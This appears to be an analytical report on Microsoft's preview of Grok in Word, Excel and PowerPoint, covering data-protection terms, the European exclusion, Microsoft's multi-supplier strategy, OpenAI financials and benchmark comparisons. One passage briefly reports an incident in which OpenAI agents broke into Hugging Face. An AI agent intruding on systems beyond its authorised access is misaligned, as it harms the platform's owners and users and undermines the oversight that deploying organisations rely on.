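Administrators can turn Grok off after enabling it. When they disable a subprocessor, users can no longer choose its models, according to Microsoft's instructions about Anthropic. Disabling Grok stops new requests from going to SpaceXAI, but it doesn't retrieve text that Copilot has already sent.

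### A US company with a London office

Suppose a consulting firm in Chicago has 2,000 Copilot licences, 300 of them for staff in London. Everyone uses a single tenant that the firm set up in the United States. An administrator enrols the firm in Frontier and enables SpaceXAI. The Chicago staff now meet all four conditions, but it is less clear whether the London staff do.

Microsoft excludes "Frontier customers in" the listed regions. A customer is normally the organisation that signs the contract, and Microsoft's notice about Claude in Word says that defaults depend on the tenant's location. If the same applies to Grok, the firm is a US customer and its London staff could use it. But the wording would also allow Microsoft to check where each user is. Quickenden mentions organisations with "tenants in multi region", which suggests that he also thought location would depend on the tenant,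 but he doesn't explain how Microsoft would treat those organisations.

If the London office has its own British tenant, that tenant can't use Grok during the preview, because the preview excludes customers in the United Kingdom. Each tenant has its own settings, so the Chicago administrator's decision doesn't affect the London one.

A cautious firm with a single tenant would ask Microsoft for a written answer and meanwhile limit Grok to a group of Chicago employees. Even then, if a Chicago manager who can open a London personnel file asks Copilot to summarise it with Grok, Copilot can send the text to SpaceXAI. British data protection law applies to the London office's personnel data whichever country the tenant is in. The firm would need to restrict who can open such files, or decide that it can justify sending them to SpaceXAI.

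### What subprocessor status changes

Microsoft explains in its overview of AI models that whether a provider is a subprocessor determines how it processes data and which contractual, privacy and compliance obligations apply. For Grok in Copilot, Shintaku reports that the customer gets the commitments in Microsoft's Product Terms and Data Protection Addendum. The Product Terms are the general conditions on which Microsoft sells its online services. The Data Protection Addendum covers how Microsoft handles customers' data, and Microsoft's *Privacy & Security Terms* make it part of that contract.

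The firm in Chicago therefore signs no contract with SpaceXAI. If SpaceXAI mishandles one of the firm's documents, the firm complains to Microsoft, which is responsible under the addendum for what its subprocessors do. Microsoft must bind SpaceXAI by a separate contract. For Anthropic, Microsoft describes this as oversight through "contractual safeguards" and technical and organisational measures.

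This helps a customer's lawyers, who can rely on a contract they have already reviewed. But the protection is legal, and the text still leaves Microsoft's systems. *OpenAI Subprocessor Role Changes Copilot’s Risk Profile* (Berry, 2026), written for the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft, makes this point about OpenAI and compares its new role as a subprocessor to Anthropic's. SpaceXAI is now a subprocessor too, so a company that chose Copilot because Microsoft ran the models itself should treat Grok as a new supplier in its risk assessment.

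Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment may not cover Grok. Under it, Microsoft promises to defend customers against certain copyright claims over what its AI products write. Shintaku's list of commitments for Grok doesn't include it, although Microsoft says it covers Anthropic's models in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The commitment may well apply to Grok anyway, since it is attached to the product, but a publisher or an advertising agency should get confirmation before using Grok.

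Microsoft gives customers at least six months' notice before an ordinary subprocessor gets access to customer data, but only 30 days for one that supports AI functions, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. In the June 2026 version of its subprocessor list, Microsoft says that administrators of Microsoft 365 tenants in the European Economic Area and the UK get automatic messages about changes, while those elsewhere may sign up for them. A US company that is eligible for Grok could therefore miss a notice if it hasn't signed up.

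That matters because Microsoft has changed the default for other subprocessors. In *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026), Microsoft told administrators that the setting for OpenAI would be off on 9 July and switch on automatically on 24 July unless they opted out. For Anthropic, Microsoft showed most commercial customers a new switch on 8 December 2025. It was already set to on, and the change took effect on 7 January 2026.

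Microsoft has announced no such plan for Grok, and Grok's reputation gives Microsoft a reason to be more careful. But Grok is off by default in the preview, and that setting may not carry over to general release. Microsoft advises administrators to verify the status of each AI subprocessor because some are on by default. An organisation that has decided against Grok should repeat that check when Microsoft announces the next stage.

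### Grok in Copilot Studio

Microsoft used a different arrangement when it added Grok 4.1 Fast to Copilot Studio on 19 February 2026. The model was available to customers in the United States, and an administrator had to opt in for the whole tenant. In its notice to administrators, Microsoft called xAI an "external model provider". The model ran on xAI's systems, outside Microsoft's. Microsoft said in its launch blog post that xAI's own terms and data protection addendum applied. Shintaku summarizes Microsoft's position at the time as "use at your own risk".

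An organisation could have both arrangements at once. Suppose its personnel department builds an agent in Copilot Studio to answer questions about parental leave, and runs it on Grok 4.1 Fast. When an employee asks the agent about a pregnancy, xAI's terms cover the question. If a colleague selects Grok in Word's Copilot to shorten a letter about the same pregnancy, Microsoft's terms apply. Both requests go to the same company, and neither employee would have an obvious way to tell that different terms apply.

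It is unclear whether Microsoft has since moved Copilot Studio to the newer arrangement. Microsoft first offered Anthropic's models under Anthropic's own terms, then withdrew that option and moved them to the newer arrangement. European customers who had accepted the earlier terms had to opt in again. If Microsoft does the same with Grok, an approval from February may not carry over.

SpaceXSI, as the company now calls itself on its website, has consumer terms for individuals who use Grok and separate enterprise terms for developers and businesses. Someone checking the older arrangement can easily find the consumer terms when searching for Grok's terms of service, but those don't govern either of the Microsoft products.

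### Training, retention and place of processing

| | Grok in Word, Excel and PowerPoint | Grok 4.1 Fast in Copilot Studio, as launched |
|---|---|---|
| Terms for the data | Microsoft's Product Terms and Data Protection Addendum | xAI's terms and data protection addendum |
| Training on customers' data | Microsoft's enterprise promise not to train foundation models on it applies | Depends on xAI's terms |
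| How long the developer keeps data | Not disclosed | Depends on xAI's terms |
| Where the model runs | Probably on SpaceXAI's systems; country not disclosed | On xAI's systems, outside Microsoft's |

Microsoft's firmest promise is about training. Shintaku reports that Grok in Copilot is covered by Enterprise Data Protection, a set of commitments under which Microsoft does not use customers' prompts, Copilot's responses or the company files Copilot draws on to train foundation models, the large general models behind such products. The Data Protection Addendum also lets a subprocessor use the data only for the service Microsoft hired it to provide. SpaceXAI should therefore not be able to train the next Grok on a customer's sales figures. Customers have to take this largely on trust, because they can't see what happens on SpaceXAI's computers.

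Much less is public about retention. According to Microsoft's subprocessor list, the companies behind its integrated technologies may "process, store, or otherwise access" customer data, so SpaceXAI may be allowed to keep some of it. The coverage of the preview gives no time limit. It also doesn't state whether SpaceXAI's employees can read requests that a safety filter has flagged, which a law firm or hospital would want to know before sending client or patient records.

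Microsoft also has not said in which country Grok processes Copilot requests. The United States is a reasonable guess, but SpaceXAI could use data centres elsewhere. The location matters outside Europe too, because Microsoft promises some customers that it will process their Copilot data in their own country. Microsoft says these commitments do not cover Anthropic's models, and they may not cover Grok either. A company with such a promise could meet all four conditions for the preview and still break its own rules by switching Grok on.

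### How Claude's settings compare

Microsoft has made Claude much easier to access than Grok. Microsoft's *Anthropic models available when editing Word documents* (2026) announced that, from the second half of May, users could choose Claude when editing in Word. Claude was off by default in the EU, EFTA and the UK, but administrators could turn it on. Elsewhere it was on by default, so administrators had to act only if they wanted to block it.

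| | Claude for editing in Word | Grok in the preview |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier enrolment | Not required | Required |
| Most regions | On by default | Off by default |
| EU, EFTA and UK | Off by default, available on request | Not available |

In the United States, Microsoft turns Claude on by default, but a company must join Frontier and change a setting to get Grok. buckleyPLANET describes Claude as already on in most commercial Copilot tenants. Far more people will therefore try Claude than Grok, regardless of which model is better, so a low number of Grok users would be weak evidence of how well Grok works.

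In Europe, administrators can switch on Claude, but they have no setting to switch on Grok.

### Why Grok is unavailable in Europe

Microsoft doesn't appear to have given a reason. The sentence Quickenden quotes says only that Grok "will not be available" in the three regions "during the preview". Windows Central also reports the exclusion without an explanation. Two possible explanations are easy to test against what Microsoft does elsewhere.

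The first possible explanation is that rules on data location keep Grok out. Microsoft has committed to storing and processing European customers' data within its EU Data Boundary, which covers the EU and EFTA. If SpaceXAI runs Grok in the United States, Grok falls outside the boundary. But Microsoft lets European administrators enable Claude, which is also outside it. The boundary doesn't cover the UK either, since Microsoft's instructions for Anthropic list British customers separately.

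Microsoft has also loosened the boundary for Copilot as a whole. schneider.im's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flex Routing* reports that flex routing has been on by default for eligible tenants in the EU and EFTA since 17 April 2026. It lets Copilot process requests outside the EU during peak demand. TechRadar warned that customers who keep it on may need a formal data protection assessment. Unlike Grok, flex routing doesn't introduce a new supplier, so the comparison is imperfect, but it shows that Microsoft will process European data abroad when it thinks its contracts allow that.

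Data location could therefore explain a switch that is off by default, as Claude's is, but it can't by itself explain why European customers have no switch.

The other guess is that Microsoft held back because European regulators were investigating Grok. buckleyPLANET lists Ofcom, the British communications regulator, and the European Commission among the authorities that opened investigations over sexual deepfakes. This explanation fits the geography better, since the UK and the EU are both on Microsoft's list. It would also explain why Claude is treated differently.

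This explanation has problems too. The California Attorney General was also investigating, yet Microsoft began the preview in the United States. Switzerland is on Microsoft's list although neither Ofcom nor the Commission has authority there. The investigations concerned images, but Microsoft has announced no image function for Grok in Copilot.

None of these objections is decisive. Even with California investigating, Microsoft would have found it hard to run a useful preview without its home market. It regularly treats the EU, EFTA and the UK as one group, so it may simply have treated Switzerland like the rest. Microsoft could also have worried about SpaceXAI's legal trouble in Europe without believing that its own product had the same fault. It would have to defend its choice of supplier to European customers, who might ask what the regulators had found.

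Another possibility is that Microsoft simply wanted to test the new arrangement in the US before completing the legal and technical work for Europe. Quickenden writes that the rollout would start in the US "as usual", and Microsoft had limited Grok in Copilot Studio to American customers in February. The phrase "during the preview" fits this explanation, although it doesn't commit Microsoft to a European release afterwards.

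The investigations probably made Microsoft more cautious, because Claude's example shows that data location alone did not keep a model out. This is an inference that Microsoft has not confirmed. A European customer can't tell whether Grok's availability depends on a contract, a data centre, a regulator's decision or just the end of the test.

### Where the rollout stood in December 2026

Grok in Word, Excel and PowerPoint was still a preview. On 13 November, buckleyPLANET described the rollout as starting with Frontier customers, the same terms used in September. The Ignite conference, which opened four days later, was the obvious occasion for Microsoft to announce a wider release.

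It seems to have passed without one. Spataro's list of manual choices in his post for the conference still left out Grok. He was describing Copilot for customers in general, so the omission suggests that Grok had not joined the standard menu, but it doesn't mean that Microsoft had ended the preview. Microsoft (2026) also promoted model choice in its live coverage of Ignite, but its example was Foundry, its catalogue for developers.

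Office Watch's *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) counted 215 features in 59 Microsoft announcements and found that only 76 were generally available that day, most of them for Azure. Several of the most prominent Copilot features still required Frontier, an extra licence or both. Limited availability was therefore common, and Grok's two months in preview are not a sign of trouble.

Microsoft moved faster with OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models. In *New models and auto-routing come to M365 Copilot*, Quickenden (2026) reported on 23 September, 11 days after the Grok announcement, that Microsoft was bringing Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol to Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Chat, Cowork and Copilot Studio. Both developers were already established in Copilot, and it is easier for Microsoft to add a new version than a new supplier.

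Microsoft had not added Grok to any more parts of Microsoft 365 Copilot either. Shintaku wrote in September that its use in general Copilot Chat was "pending evaluation of use cases", and there is no later report that Microsoft completed the evaluation. The preview also excluded Outlook and Teams. Office in Copilot has been generally available since Ignite, but Microsoft has not said whether Frontier customers can use Grok there as well as in the ordinary programs.

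Grok became more widely available in GitHub Copilot, where GitHub offered Grok 4.7 on both individual and business plans. This changed nothing for users of the Office programs, so a programmer may have Grok at work while a colleague who writes reports in Word does not.

The European exclusion also appears to be unchanged. For government customers, Claude is again the closest guide. According to Microsoft's instructions for Anthropic's models, written before the end of February 2026, the models were not available at that time in the US government clouds (GCC, GCC High and DoD), and administrators there did not see a switch for them. Microsoft's stated reason was that the models lacked certification under FedRAMP, the federal security programme for cloud services.

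Microsoft has announced no plans for Grok in those clouds, and a preview model is unlikely to arrive there before Claude. SpaceXAI advertises a version of Grok for governments on its website, but an agency that buys it from SpaceXAI doesn't get Grok in Copilot.

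## Why does Microsoft want models from several companies?

Microsoft uses several suppliers mainly to make Copilot cheaper to run and to avoid relying on OpenAI alone. It also says that customers want a choice of models and that Copilot should keep working if one model becomes unavailable. These reasons explain the use of Claude and MAI, Microsoft's own model family, well, but they explain Grok less well, because few customers can use it and Microsoft has not described it as cheaper or better than the models Copilot already had.

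### From OpenAI alone to four model families

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019. It has committed $13 billion and had paid $11.9 billion of that by 30 June 2026, according to *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温*, an article on the Chinese business news site Yicai (陆, 2026). Copilot used only OpenAI's models when Microsoft launched it in 2023.

Developers got a wider choice of models before office workers did. In May 2025 Microsoft announced that it would host Grok 3 in Foundry, its catalogue for developers, alongside models from Meta and two European start-ups, Mistral and Black Forest Labs. Microsoft earns money from the computing whichever model a developer picks. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, said on Microsoft's July 2026 earnings call that demand was growing "no matter what model is chosen". Adding Grok to the catalogue was therefore weak evidence of which models Microsoft wanted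 for its own products, although Profit saw the announcement as a shift in the company's approach to AI partners.

On 24 September 2025, Microsoft added Claude to Copilot Studio and to Researcher, the Copilot agent that writes reports. In the same announcement, Microsoft said Copilot would "continue to be powered by OpenAI's latest models". Claude started out much as Grok did a year later. Customers had to opt in, Researcher users got it through the Frontier program, and the models ran outside Microsoft's systems.

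| Date | Product | What Microsoft added |
|---|---|---|
| 19 May 2025 | Foundry | Grok 3 |
| 24 September 2025 | Researcher and Copilot Studio | Claude |
| 29 September 2025 | Foundry | Grok 4 |
| 19 February 2026 | Copilot Studio | Grok 4.1 Fast, for US customers |
| May 2026 | Copilot in Word | Claude for editing |
| July 2026 (reported) | Excel and Outlook | MAI models for some requests |
| August 2026 | GitHub Copilot | Grok 4.6 |
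| 12 September 2026 | Copilot in Word, Excel and PowerPoint | Grok, for Frontier customers |

Grok reached the Office programs 16 months after it was added to Foundry. Claude became a default option for most commercial customers in January 2026, 15 weeks after it was added to Copilot. By early December, Grok had been in the Office programs for 12 weeks, so it was not yet behind Claude's schedule.

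### The new terms with OpenAI

While Microsoft was adding suppliers, it also renegotiated its partnership with OpenAI twice.

The first new agreement, in October 2025, extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models through 2032 and committed OpenAI to buying another $250 billion of Azure services, according to VectorShift. According to Game Industry Library's (2026) summary of Microsoft's quarterly filing, Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI "on an as-converted basis", which counts holdings that can be turned into shares as if they already had been. Microsoft also kept exclusive rights to offer OpenAI's models to developers, according to StatementDog's summary of the October 2025 earnings call, *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q1 法說會逐字稿*.

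The exclusivity lasted another six months. In February 2026 OpenAI announced a partnership with Amazon, Microsoft's rival in cloud computing. Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion, and OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to an existing $38 billion cloud contract, according to Index.vn. Directions on Microsoft (2026) says Microsoft "made some noises about disputing" the deal but took no legal action.

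On 27 April 2026 the two companies amended their agreement again. Microsoft (2026) published these terms:

- Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.
- OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider. They still appear first on Azure, unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support what they need.
- Microsoft stops paying OpenAI a share of revenue.
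- OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, at the same percentage but with a cap on the total.

OpenAI pays Microsoft a rate of 20 percent, according to a CNBC source cited by Quartz (2026). The payments no longer depend on whether OpenAI has built artificial general intelligence, a system that rivals or exceeds human intelligence. Under the earlier terms, Microsoft had to assess whether OpenAI had done so before it could calculate what it was owed.

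The most important term for Copilot is the licence, which lets Microsoft use OpenAI's models until 2032 even if relations get worse. Microsoft therefore doesn't need Grok to protect itself against losing GPT altogether. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) explains that the amendment also made GPT cheaper for Microsoft to resell, because it ended Microsoft's payments on the OpenAI products it sold through its cloud.

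Microsoft gave up an advantage over other cloud companies. Once Amazon could sell the same GPT models, Microsoft had more reason to compete on its range of models and on what it had built around them. Grok adds to that range, although Microsoft had been widening it for almost a year before the amendment.

### Microsoft's own models

Microsoft introduced seven MAI models around the start of June 2026. One of them, MAI-Thinking-1, matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at programming in a blind test that Microsoft ran itself, according to InternetUA's *Менше витрат на ШІ. Microsoft замінює ChatGPT і Claude власними моделями* (2026).

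On 7 July Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had begun using MAI models in Excel and Outlook for work that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had mostly done before. *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026) described this as "chipping away" at Microsoft's reliance on its partners. InternetUA, relaying Bloomberg, put the initial volume at tens of thousands of requests a week. Copilot had over 30 million paid seats that month, so even 90,000 requests a week would be fewer than one for every 300 seats.

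Three weeks later, on Microsoft's July call, Nadella described a larger role for MAI models. He said that in Excel, MAI-Code-1-Flash delivered "comparable quality to GPT-5.6 for the most common tasks" at significantly lower cost. In PowerPoint, MAI-Image-2.5 had cut the cost of graphics chips by up to 84 percent. Copilot Chat and the rest of PowerPoint would get MAI models next, according to *Microsoft remplace les modèles d'OpenAI et d'Anthropic au sein de GitHub Copilot*, published by the French site Developpez.com. Constantin reports that Microsoft launched more models at Ignite in November, led by MAI Code 2.

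Microsoft made these measurements itself, and they cover only "the most common tasks", not the harder ones where GPT may still be clearly better. Still, the figures show that Microsoft expects to save money on simple requests. A user who asks Excel for a simple total doesn't need the most capable model and probably won't notice which one produced the total.

### Cost per request

Microsoft has to cover the cost of most requests in Word, Excel and PowerPoint from Copilot's fixed monthly fee. At public prices, the cost of using large models can add up quickly. InternetUA lists GPT-5.5 at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs $10 for input and $50 for output.

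Suppose a request sends the model 20,000 tokens of instructions and document text, and the model writes a 1,000-token reply. At those prices, the request costs 13 cents with GPT-5.5 and 25 cents with Fable 5. Six such requests to Fable 5 every working day would use up the whole fee from a user's $30 licence.

Microsoft pays less than these prices for some of its AI use, because it gets discounts from OpenAI and runs some OpenAI models on its own hardware, where its cost is mainly chips and electricity. Still, cost has become a concern. According to InternetUA, Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft AI, has called Anthropic a very expensive supplier and said Microsoft wants to reduce and eventually end its spending on Anthropic. Wheatley (2026), in *Microsoft is reportedly ditching OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models*, also gives cost as the reason for the July switch. Hood told investors that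 using a wider range of models was "a margin improvement opportunity".

This is the best-documented motive, but most of the evidence concerns Microsoft's own MAI models. Microsoft designs them together with its Maia chips and says the combination delivers 40 percent better performance per watt. Grok probably runs on SpaceXAI's computers, and Microsoft presumably pays for that. The companies have not disclosed the price, so Grok could cost Microsoft less than Claude but more than an MAI model.

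### Bargaining power

A customer that can easily switch suppliers can more easily refuse a price increase. Microsoft hasn't publicly given this as a reason for adding Grok, so the evidence is indirect. The best evidence is that Copilot's design lets Microsoft replace one model with another. Suppliers know this, so they are more likely to believe Microsoft if it threatens to leave.

The timing also fits, since Microsoft added Claude to Copilot about a month before it signed the October 2025 agreement with OpenAI. But this is weak evidence, because talks on an agreement of that size were probably far along by then, and Microsoft had other good reasons to want Claude.

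Microsoft's OpenAI licence, which runs through 2032, already gives it more protection against OpenAI than Grok could. The two companies may still have something to negotiate, because OpenAI runs GPT-5.6 and later models for Copilot on its own systems and the published terms don't state what Microsoft pays for that. Suleyman's complaint suggests that Microsoft would welcome more leverage on price with Anthropic.

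Grok adds to that leverage only if Microsoft can move work to it. In December 2026 Microsoft couldn't move much, because Grok was off by default and unavailable to customers in most of Europe. MAI is a more credible alternative, since Microsoft can put it into Excel without asking users to choose it.

### Outages and shortages

Nadella said in July that separating Copilot from any one model brings "business continuity and resilience". When an analyst asked about security software, he said that customers can't be "left high and dry" if a model goes away. He also mentioned the incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He concluded from it that a company may need a second model to repair the damage one model has caused, and that it shouldn't be "subject to the refusals of one model".

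Those examples are about security teams, for whom an unavailable model can be an emergency, whereas in Word it is more often a nuisance. Grok could still be a useful backup where an organisation has enabled it, but Microsoft hasn't said whether Auto would switch to it during an outage.

Adding another model supplier doesn't help when the fault is in Microsoft's own systems. In November 2026, for example, a Microsoft 365 outage took down Outlook and Teams around the world, and Nadella opened his Ignite keynote by apologizing for it, as Constantin reports.

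A shortage of computing power may be a better reason for Microsoft to want Grok. Microsoft already couldn't meet all the demand for Azure in October 2025, and in July 2026 Hood said that demand still exceeded supply "in a relatively extreme moment". If Grok runs in SpaceXAI's data centres, every request that Copilot sends there frees some of Microsoft's chips for other work. Microsoft hasn't mentioned this advantage, and the preview is too small for it to matter yet, but it would grow with use.

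### Customer demand and differences in quality

On Microsoft's July call, Nadella said that customers want to choose a model for each task based on quality, cost, compliance and latency (how long a user waits for an answer). He said the number of customers building with models from more than one provider had grown fivefold since the start of the year. He gave the example of the clothing company Levi Strauss, which uses OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as it brings more than 1,000 agents onto one platform.

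Nadella didn't give the starting number for the fivefold increase, so it may have been small. The figure also covers companies that build their own agents in Foundry, where choosing a model is part of the job. People who use Copilot in Word seem much less interested in choosing, since 90 percent of Copilot queries go through Auto. An IT department may want the choice even if most employees ignore it, for instance because its own tests favour one model for financial work. None of this is evidence that customers were asking for Grok. Microsoft described the preview partly as a way to find out how customers would use Grok.

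Differences in quality were a stronger reason for adding Claude. Foley (2025), in *Microsoft Begins Rolling Out More Model and Agent Options for M365 Copilot*, relayed reports that Claude had outperformed GPT in Microsoft's own tests. Other reports said that Microsoft wanted to avoid depending too much on OpenAI, and both accounts may be true. Officially, Microsoft said only that it wanted to bring customers "the best AI innovation from across the industry".

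Mixing models can also be worthwhile when none is best at everything. In Microsoft's security software, a small MAI model does 90 percent of the tasks and a larger model from another developer does the rest. Nadella said this combination matched the performance of Anthropic's Mythos model at half the cost. Office work could be split the same way, with a cheap model formatting tables and a stronger one checking budgets.

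Microsoft has published no such result for Grok. In its February announcement about Copilot Studio, it recommended Grok 4.1 Fast for large amounts of context, "deep tool use" and complex workflows. Its September announcement covered Grok in general, with no guidance on when to choose it.

### OpenAI as a competitor

OpenAI sells AI products to many of the same companies that Microsoft wants as Copilot customers. By May 2025, this competition and OpenAI's growing demands for computing power had caused friction between the two companies, according to a Financial Times report cited by Stocktwits.

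OpenAI was unhappy with the arrangement too. In an April 2026 memo, its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, complained that the Microsoft partnership limited OpenAI's reach among businesses, Index.vn reports. Amazon's cloud division has since become the only outside cloud company to distribute OpenAI's platform for businesses. (That platform is called Frontier, but it has nothing to do with Microsoft's early-access program.)

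This gives Microsoft a good reason to want alternatives. A supplier that also sells its own assistant could put its best features there first, or use what it learns from business customers to win them away from Microsoft. Nadella has used a version of this worry as a sales argument, telling analysts that companies would judge AI providers by whether they help customers create knowledge or simply take it.

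Grok does little to reduce Microsoft's dependence on rivals, because SpaceXAI's own Office add-ins also compete with Copilot. Adding Grok spreads that dependence across more companies. Only Microsoft's own MAI models let it serve a request without relying on a rival's model.

### Does Grok mark a shift away from OpenAI?

Mullick reasonably called Grok's arrival "another step" in making Copilot a product with several models, but that doesn't mean Microsoft now depends much less on OpenAI. OpenAI supplies models for Copilot, buys computing from Azure, and is one of Microsoft's largest investments. The Grok preview could directly affect only the supply of models.

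| OpenAI's role | Latest evidence | Direct effect of the Grok preview |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Licence through 2032; share of Copilot requests unpublished | Could replace a small share of requests |
| Customer | $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in July to September 2026 | None |
| Investment | Stake of about 27 percent | None |

In January 2026 Microsoft listed running OpenAI's models for its Copilots among its "highest volume workloads". It hasn't published how many Copilot requests now go to GPT, Claude, MAI or Grok. The default setting is Auto rather than GPT, so Microsoft can move work between models without telling users. OpenAI's models probably still handle the largest share, but that is a guess based on the company's head start.

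Even under generous assumptions, the preview could change little. If 5 percent of all Copilot requests came from people who can use Grok, and those people chose a model themselves for one request in ten and picked Grok half of those times, Grok would handle 0.25 percent of all requests. If Auto also sent Grok a fifth of their other requests, the total would be only a little over 1 percent.

Microsoft increasingly depends on OpenAI as a customer. OpenAI accounted for $24.1 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the year to June 2026, according to 陆, or about 7 percent of the total. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that it brought in $10 billion in the following quarter, about 11 percent of revenue. That was more than Microsoft earned from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows licences and Surface devices.

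OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue is far higher, at around 70 percent (Corden, 2026, *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*). 陆 explains the calculation. In the spring, Nadella said that Microsoft's AI business was bringing in more than $37 billion at an annual rate, up 123 percent. From this, 陆 estimated AI revenue of about $34 billion for the fiscal year, and the $24.1 billion from OpenAI is roughly 70 percent of that.

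The 70 percent estimate is rough. An annual rate extrapolates from a short period to a full year, and actual revenue can differ a lot in a business growing this fast. The $24.1 billion also includes OpenAI's revenue-share payments, which Microsoft may not count as AI revenue. The estimate covers only how much of Microsoft's AI revenue comes from OpenAI, so it doesn't show how much of Copilot's work OpenAI's models do.

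OpenAI also accounts for a large share of Microsoft's contracted revenue, money that customers have agreed to pay but Microsoft has not yet recorded as revenue. The last explicit figure is from January 2026, when OpenAI's share was 45 percent, according to StatementDog's *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. The total was then $625 billion, so OpenAI's share was about $281 billion.

Later figures allow only a minimum estimate of OpenAI's share. Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q4* shows that contracted revenue rose from $368 billion in June 2025 to $678 billion in June 2026. Hood said that it grew by 25 percent excluding OpenAI. Even if the entire 2025 total came from other customers, their contracts would have grown to only $460 billion by June 2026. OpenAI therefore accounted for at least $218 billion, or 32 percent of the 2026 total.

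The true share was probably higher than that, because OpenAI already had contracts with Microsoft in 2025. It was probably below January's 45 percent, since customers other than the leading AI developers accounted for all the growth between March and June. By the end of September the total had barely changed, at $677 billion, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results. More Azure business from other customers reduces this kind of dependence, but Grok in Word doesn't bring that business.

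Microsoft's stake in OpenAI can move its profits by billions of dollars. Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026) reports that Microsoft's OpenAI investments produced a net gain of $207 million in the quarter to September 2026, after a net loss of $3.09 billion a year earlier. Net income rose by 32 percent, or by 18 percent excluding the effect of those investments.

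The figure of about 27 percent may be slightly out of date. OpenAI raised $122 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to the aggregator Particle News, which estimated Microsoft's stake at $228 billion. If OpenAI issued new shares to raise this money, Microsoft's percentage would normally have fallen. Either way, Microsoft has a strong interest in OpenAI's success. If Grok took a lot of business from OpenAI, Microsoft would lose a little as a shareholder but gain a choice of supplier.

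Microsoft has also spread its AI investments, putting money into Anthropic and Mistral. Its Anthropic stake produced a $3.2 billion gain in the quarter to June 2026.

Microsoft took the decisive step away from using OpenAI as Copilot's only supplier when it added Claude in September 2025. It went further with MAI in 2026 and later with Grok. Over the same period, OpenAI became more important to Microsoft as a customer.

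### The drawbacks of more suppliers

Adding a supplier also adds work for Microsoft's customers. When Microsoft first added Claude to Copilot, Foley warned customers to read the terms carefully. Anthropic's models ran on Amazon's cloud, and customers who used them gave up Microsoft's data protection terms, its promises about where data is processed, and its copyright commitment. Microsoft's own contract now covers both Claude and Grok in the Office programs, which removes much of the problem.

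However, a shared contract doesn't make the models behave alike. A bank that has approved GPT for summarising loan files would have to repeat its tests for Claude and Grok, and again when Microsoft changes a model's version. Employees may get different answers to the same question without knowing why. Microsoft has to do similar work on a larger scale. It reviews each model before offering it and has to keep Copilot's instructions and safety checks working with all of them.

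New suppliers can also become new dependencies, and Claude is the clearest example. Microsoft added Claude in September 2025, amid reports that it wanted to rely less on OpenAI. By July 2026 it was moving some work from both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to MAI, and Suleyman was complaining about Anthropic's prices. With Grok, Microsoft depends on a company whose owner has sued Microsoft.

MAI avoids some of these problems, but Microsoft has to pay to train the models and keep improving them as OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI release better ones. If MAI falls behind, Microsoft will have to either buy more from other companies again or give Copilot users weaker answers. Using both MAI and outside models is a reasonable hedge, and Nadella has said Microsoft will keep using the strongest outside models where they are worth the price.

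Of these models, Claude and MAI currently matter much more than Grok. Claude is on by default for most customers outside Europe, and MAI handles common Excel tasks even for people who don't know it exists. On the July call, Nadella gave cost or performance figures for four MAI models but mentioned xAI only in a list of Foundry's suppliers. Grok would become far more important if Microsoft turned it on by default, because Auto could then send it work from people who never open the model menu.

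## How well does Grok do office work compared with GPT and Claude?

No one appears to have published a test of Grok inside Copilot. In tests of the models on their own, Grok 4.7 does worse at office work than the best versions of Claude. Its results are close to GPT's, better on some tasks and worse on others. Grok's price per token is low, but in the broadest recent measurement it cost far more per task than GPT and Claude did at settings that earned the same score.

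### Why tests outside Copilot are only a rough guide

In November, buckleyPLANET compared Grok and Claude for Copilot administrators using public benchmarks and list prices. Those describe the model alone, but Copilot users also get Microsoft's system prompt, grounding and editing tools. Microsoft argues that these additions matter. One of its marketing pages compares Copilot with Anthropic's Claude Enterprise on the same prompts and presents Work IQ, the layer that supplies company data, as Copilot's advantage.

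A model's performance can depend as much on its tools as on the data. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gives each model an offline Linux computer for its main test of office work. The model writes code to create its files and can take up to 500 turns. In Copilot, the model uses Microsoft's commands to work on a file the user has open. A model that is good at building a workbook in code may still use those commands poorly.

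Another difference is effort, meaning how long a model reasons before it answers. Most published scores use a high setting. On 30 October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* listed Claude Opus 5.5's overall index score as 58 at its highest setting and 35 at its lowest. Grok 4.7's best score was also 35. If Copilot runs Claude on low effort to save time and money, much of Claude's published lead could disappear.

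### Grok's fall from third place

When SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 61 points on the Intelligence Index, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and behind only Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. That ranking is out of date because competitors have released stronger models and Artificial Analysis has replaced many of the tests.

| Date in 2026 | Grok | GPT | Claude |
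|---|---|---|---|
| 12 August | Grok 4.6: 61 | GPT-5.6 Sol: about 61 | Opus 5: 63 |
| September, after new tests | Grok 4.6: 44 | GPT-6 Astra: 53 | Fable 5.1: 53 |
| 30 October, after more new tests | Grok 4.7: 35 | GPT-6 Astra: 57 | Opus 5.5: 58 |

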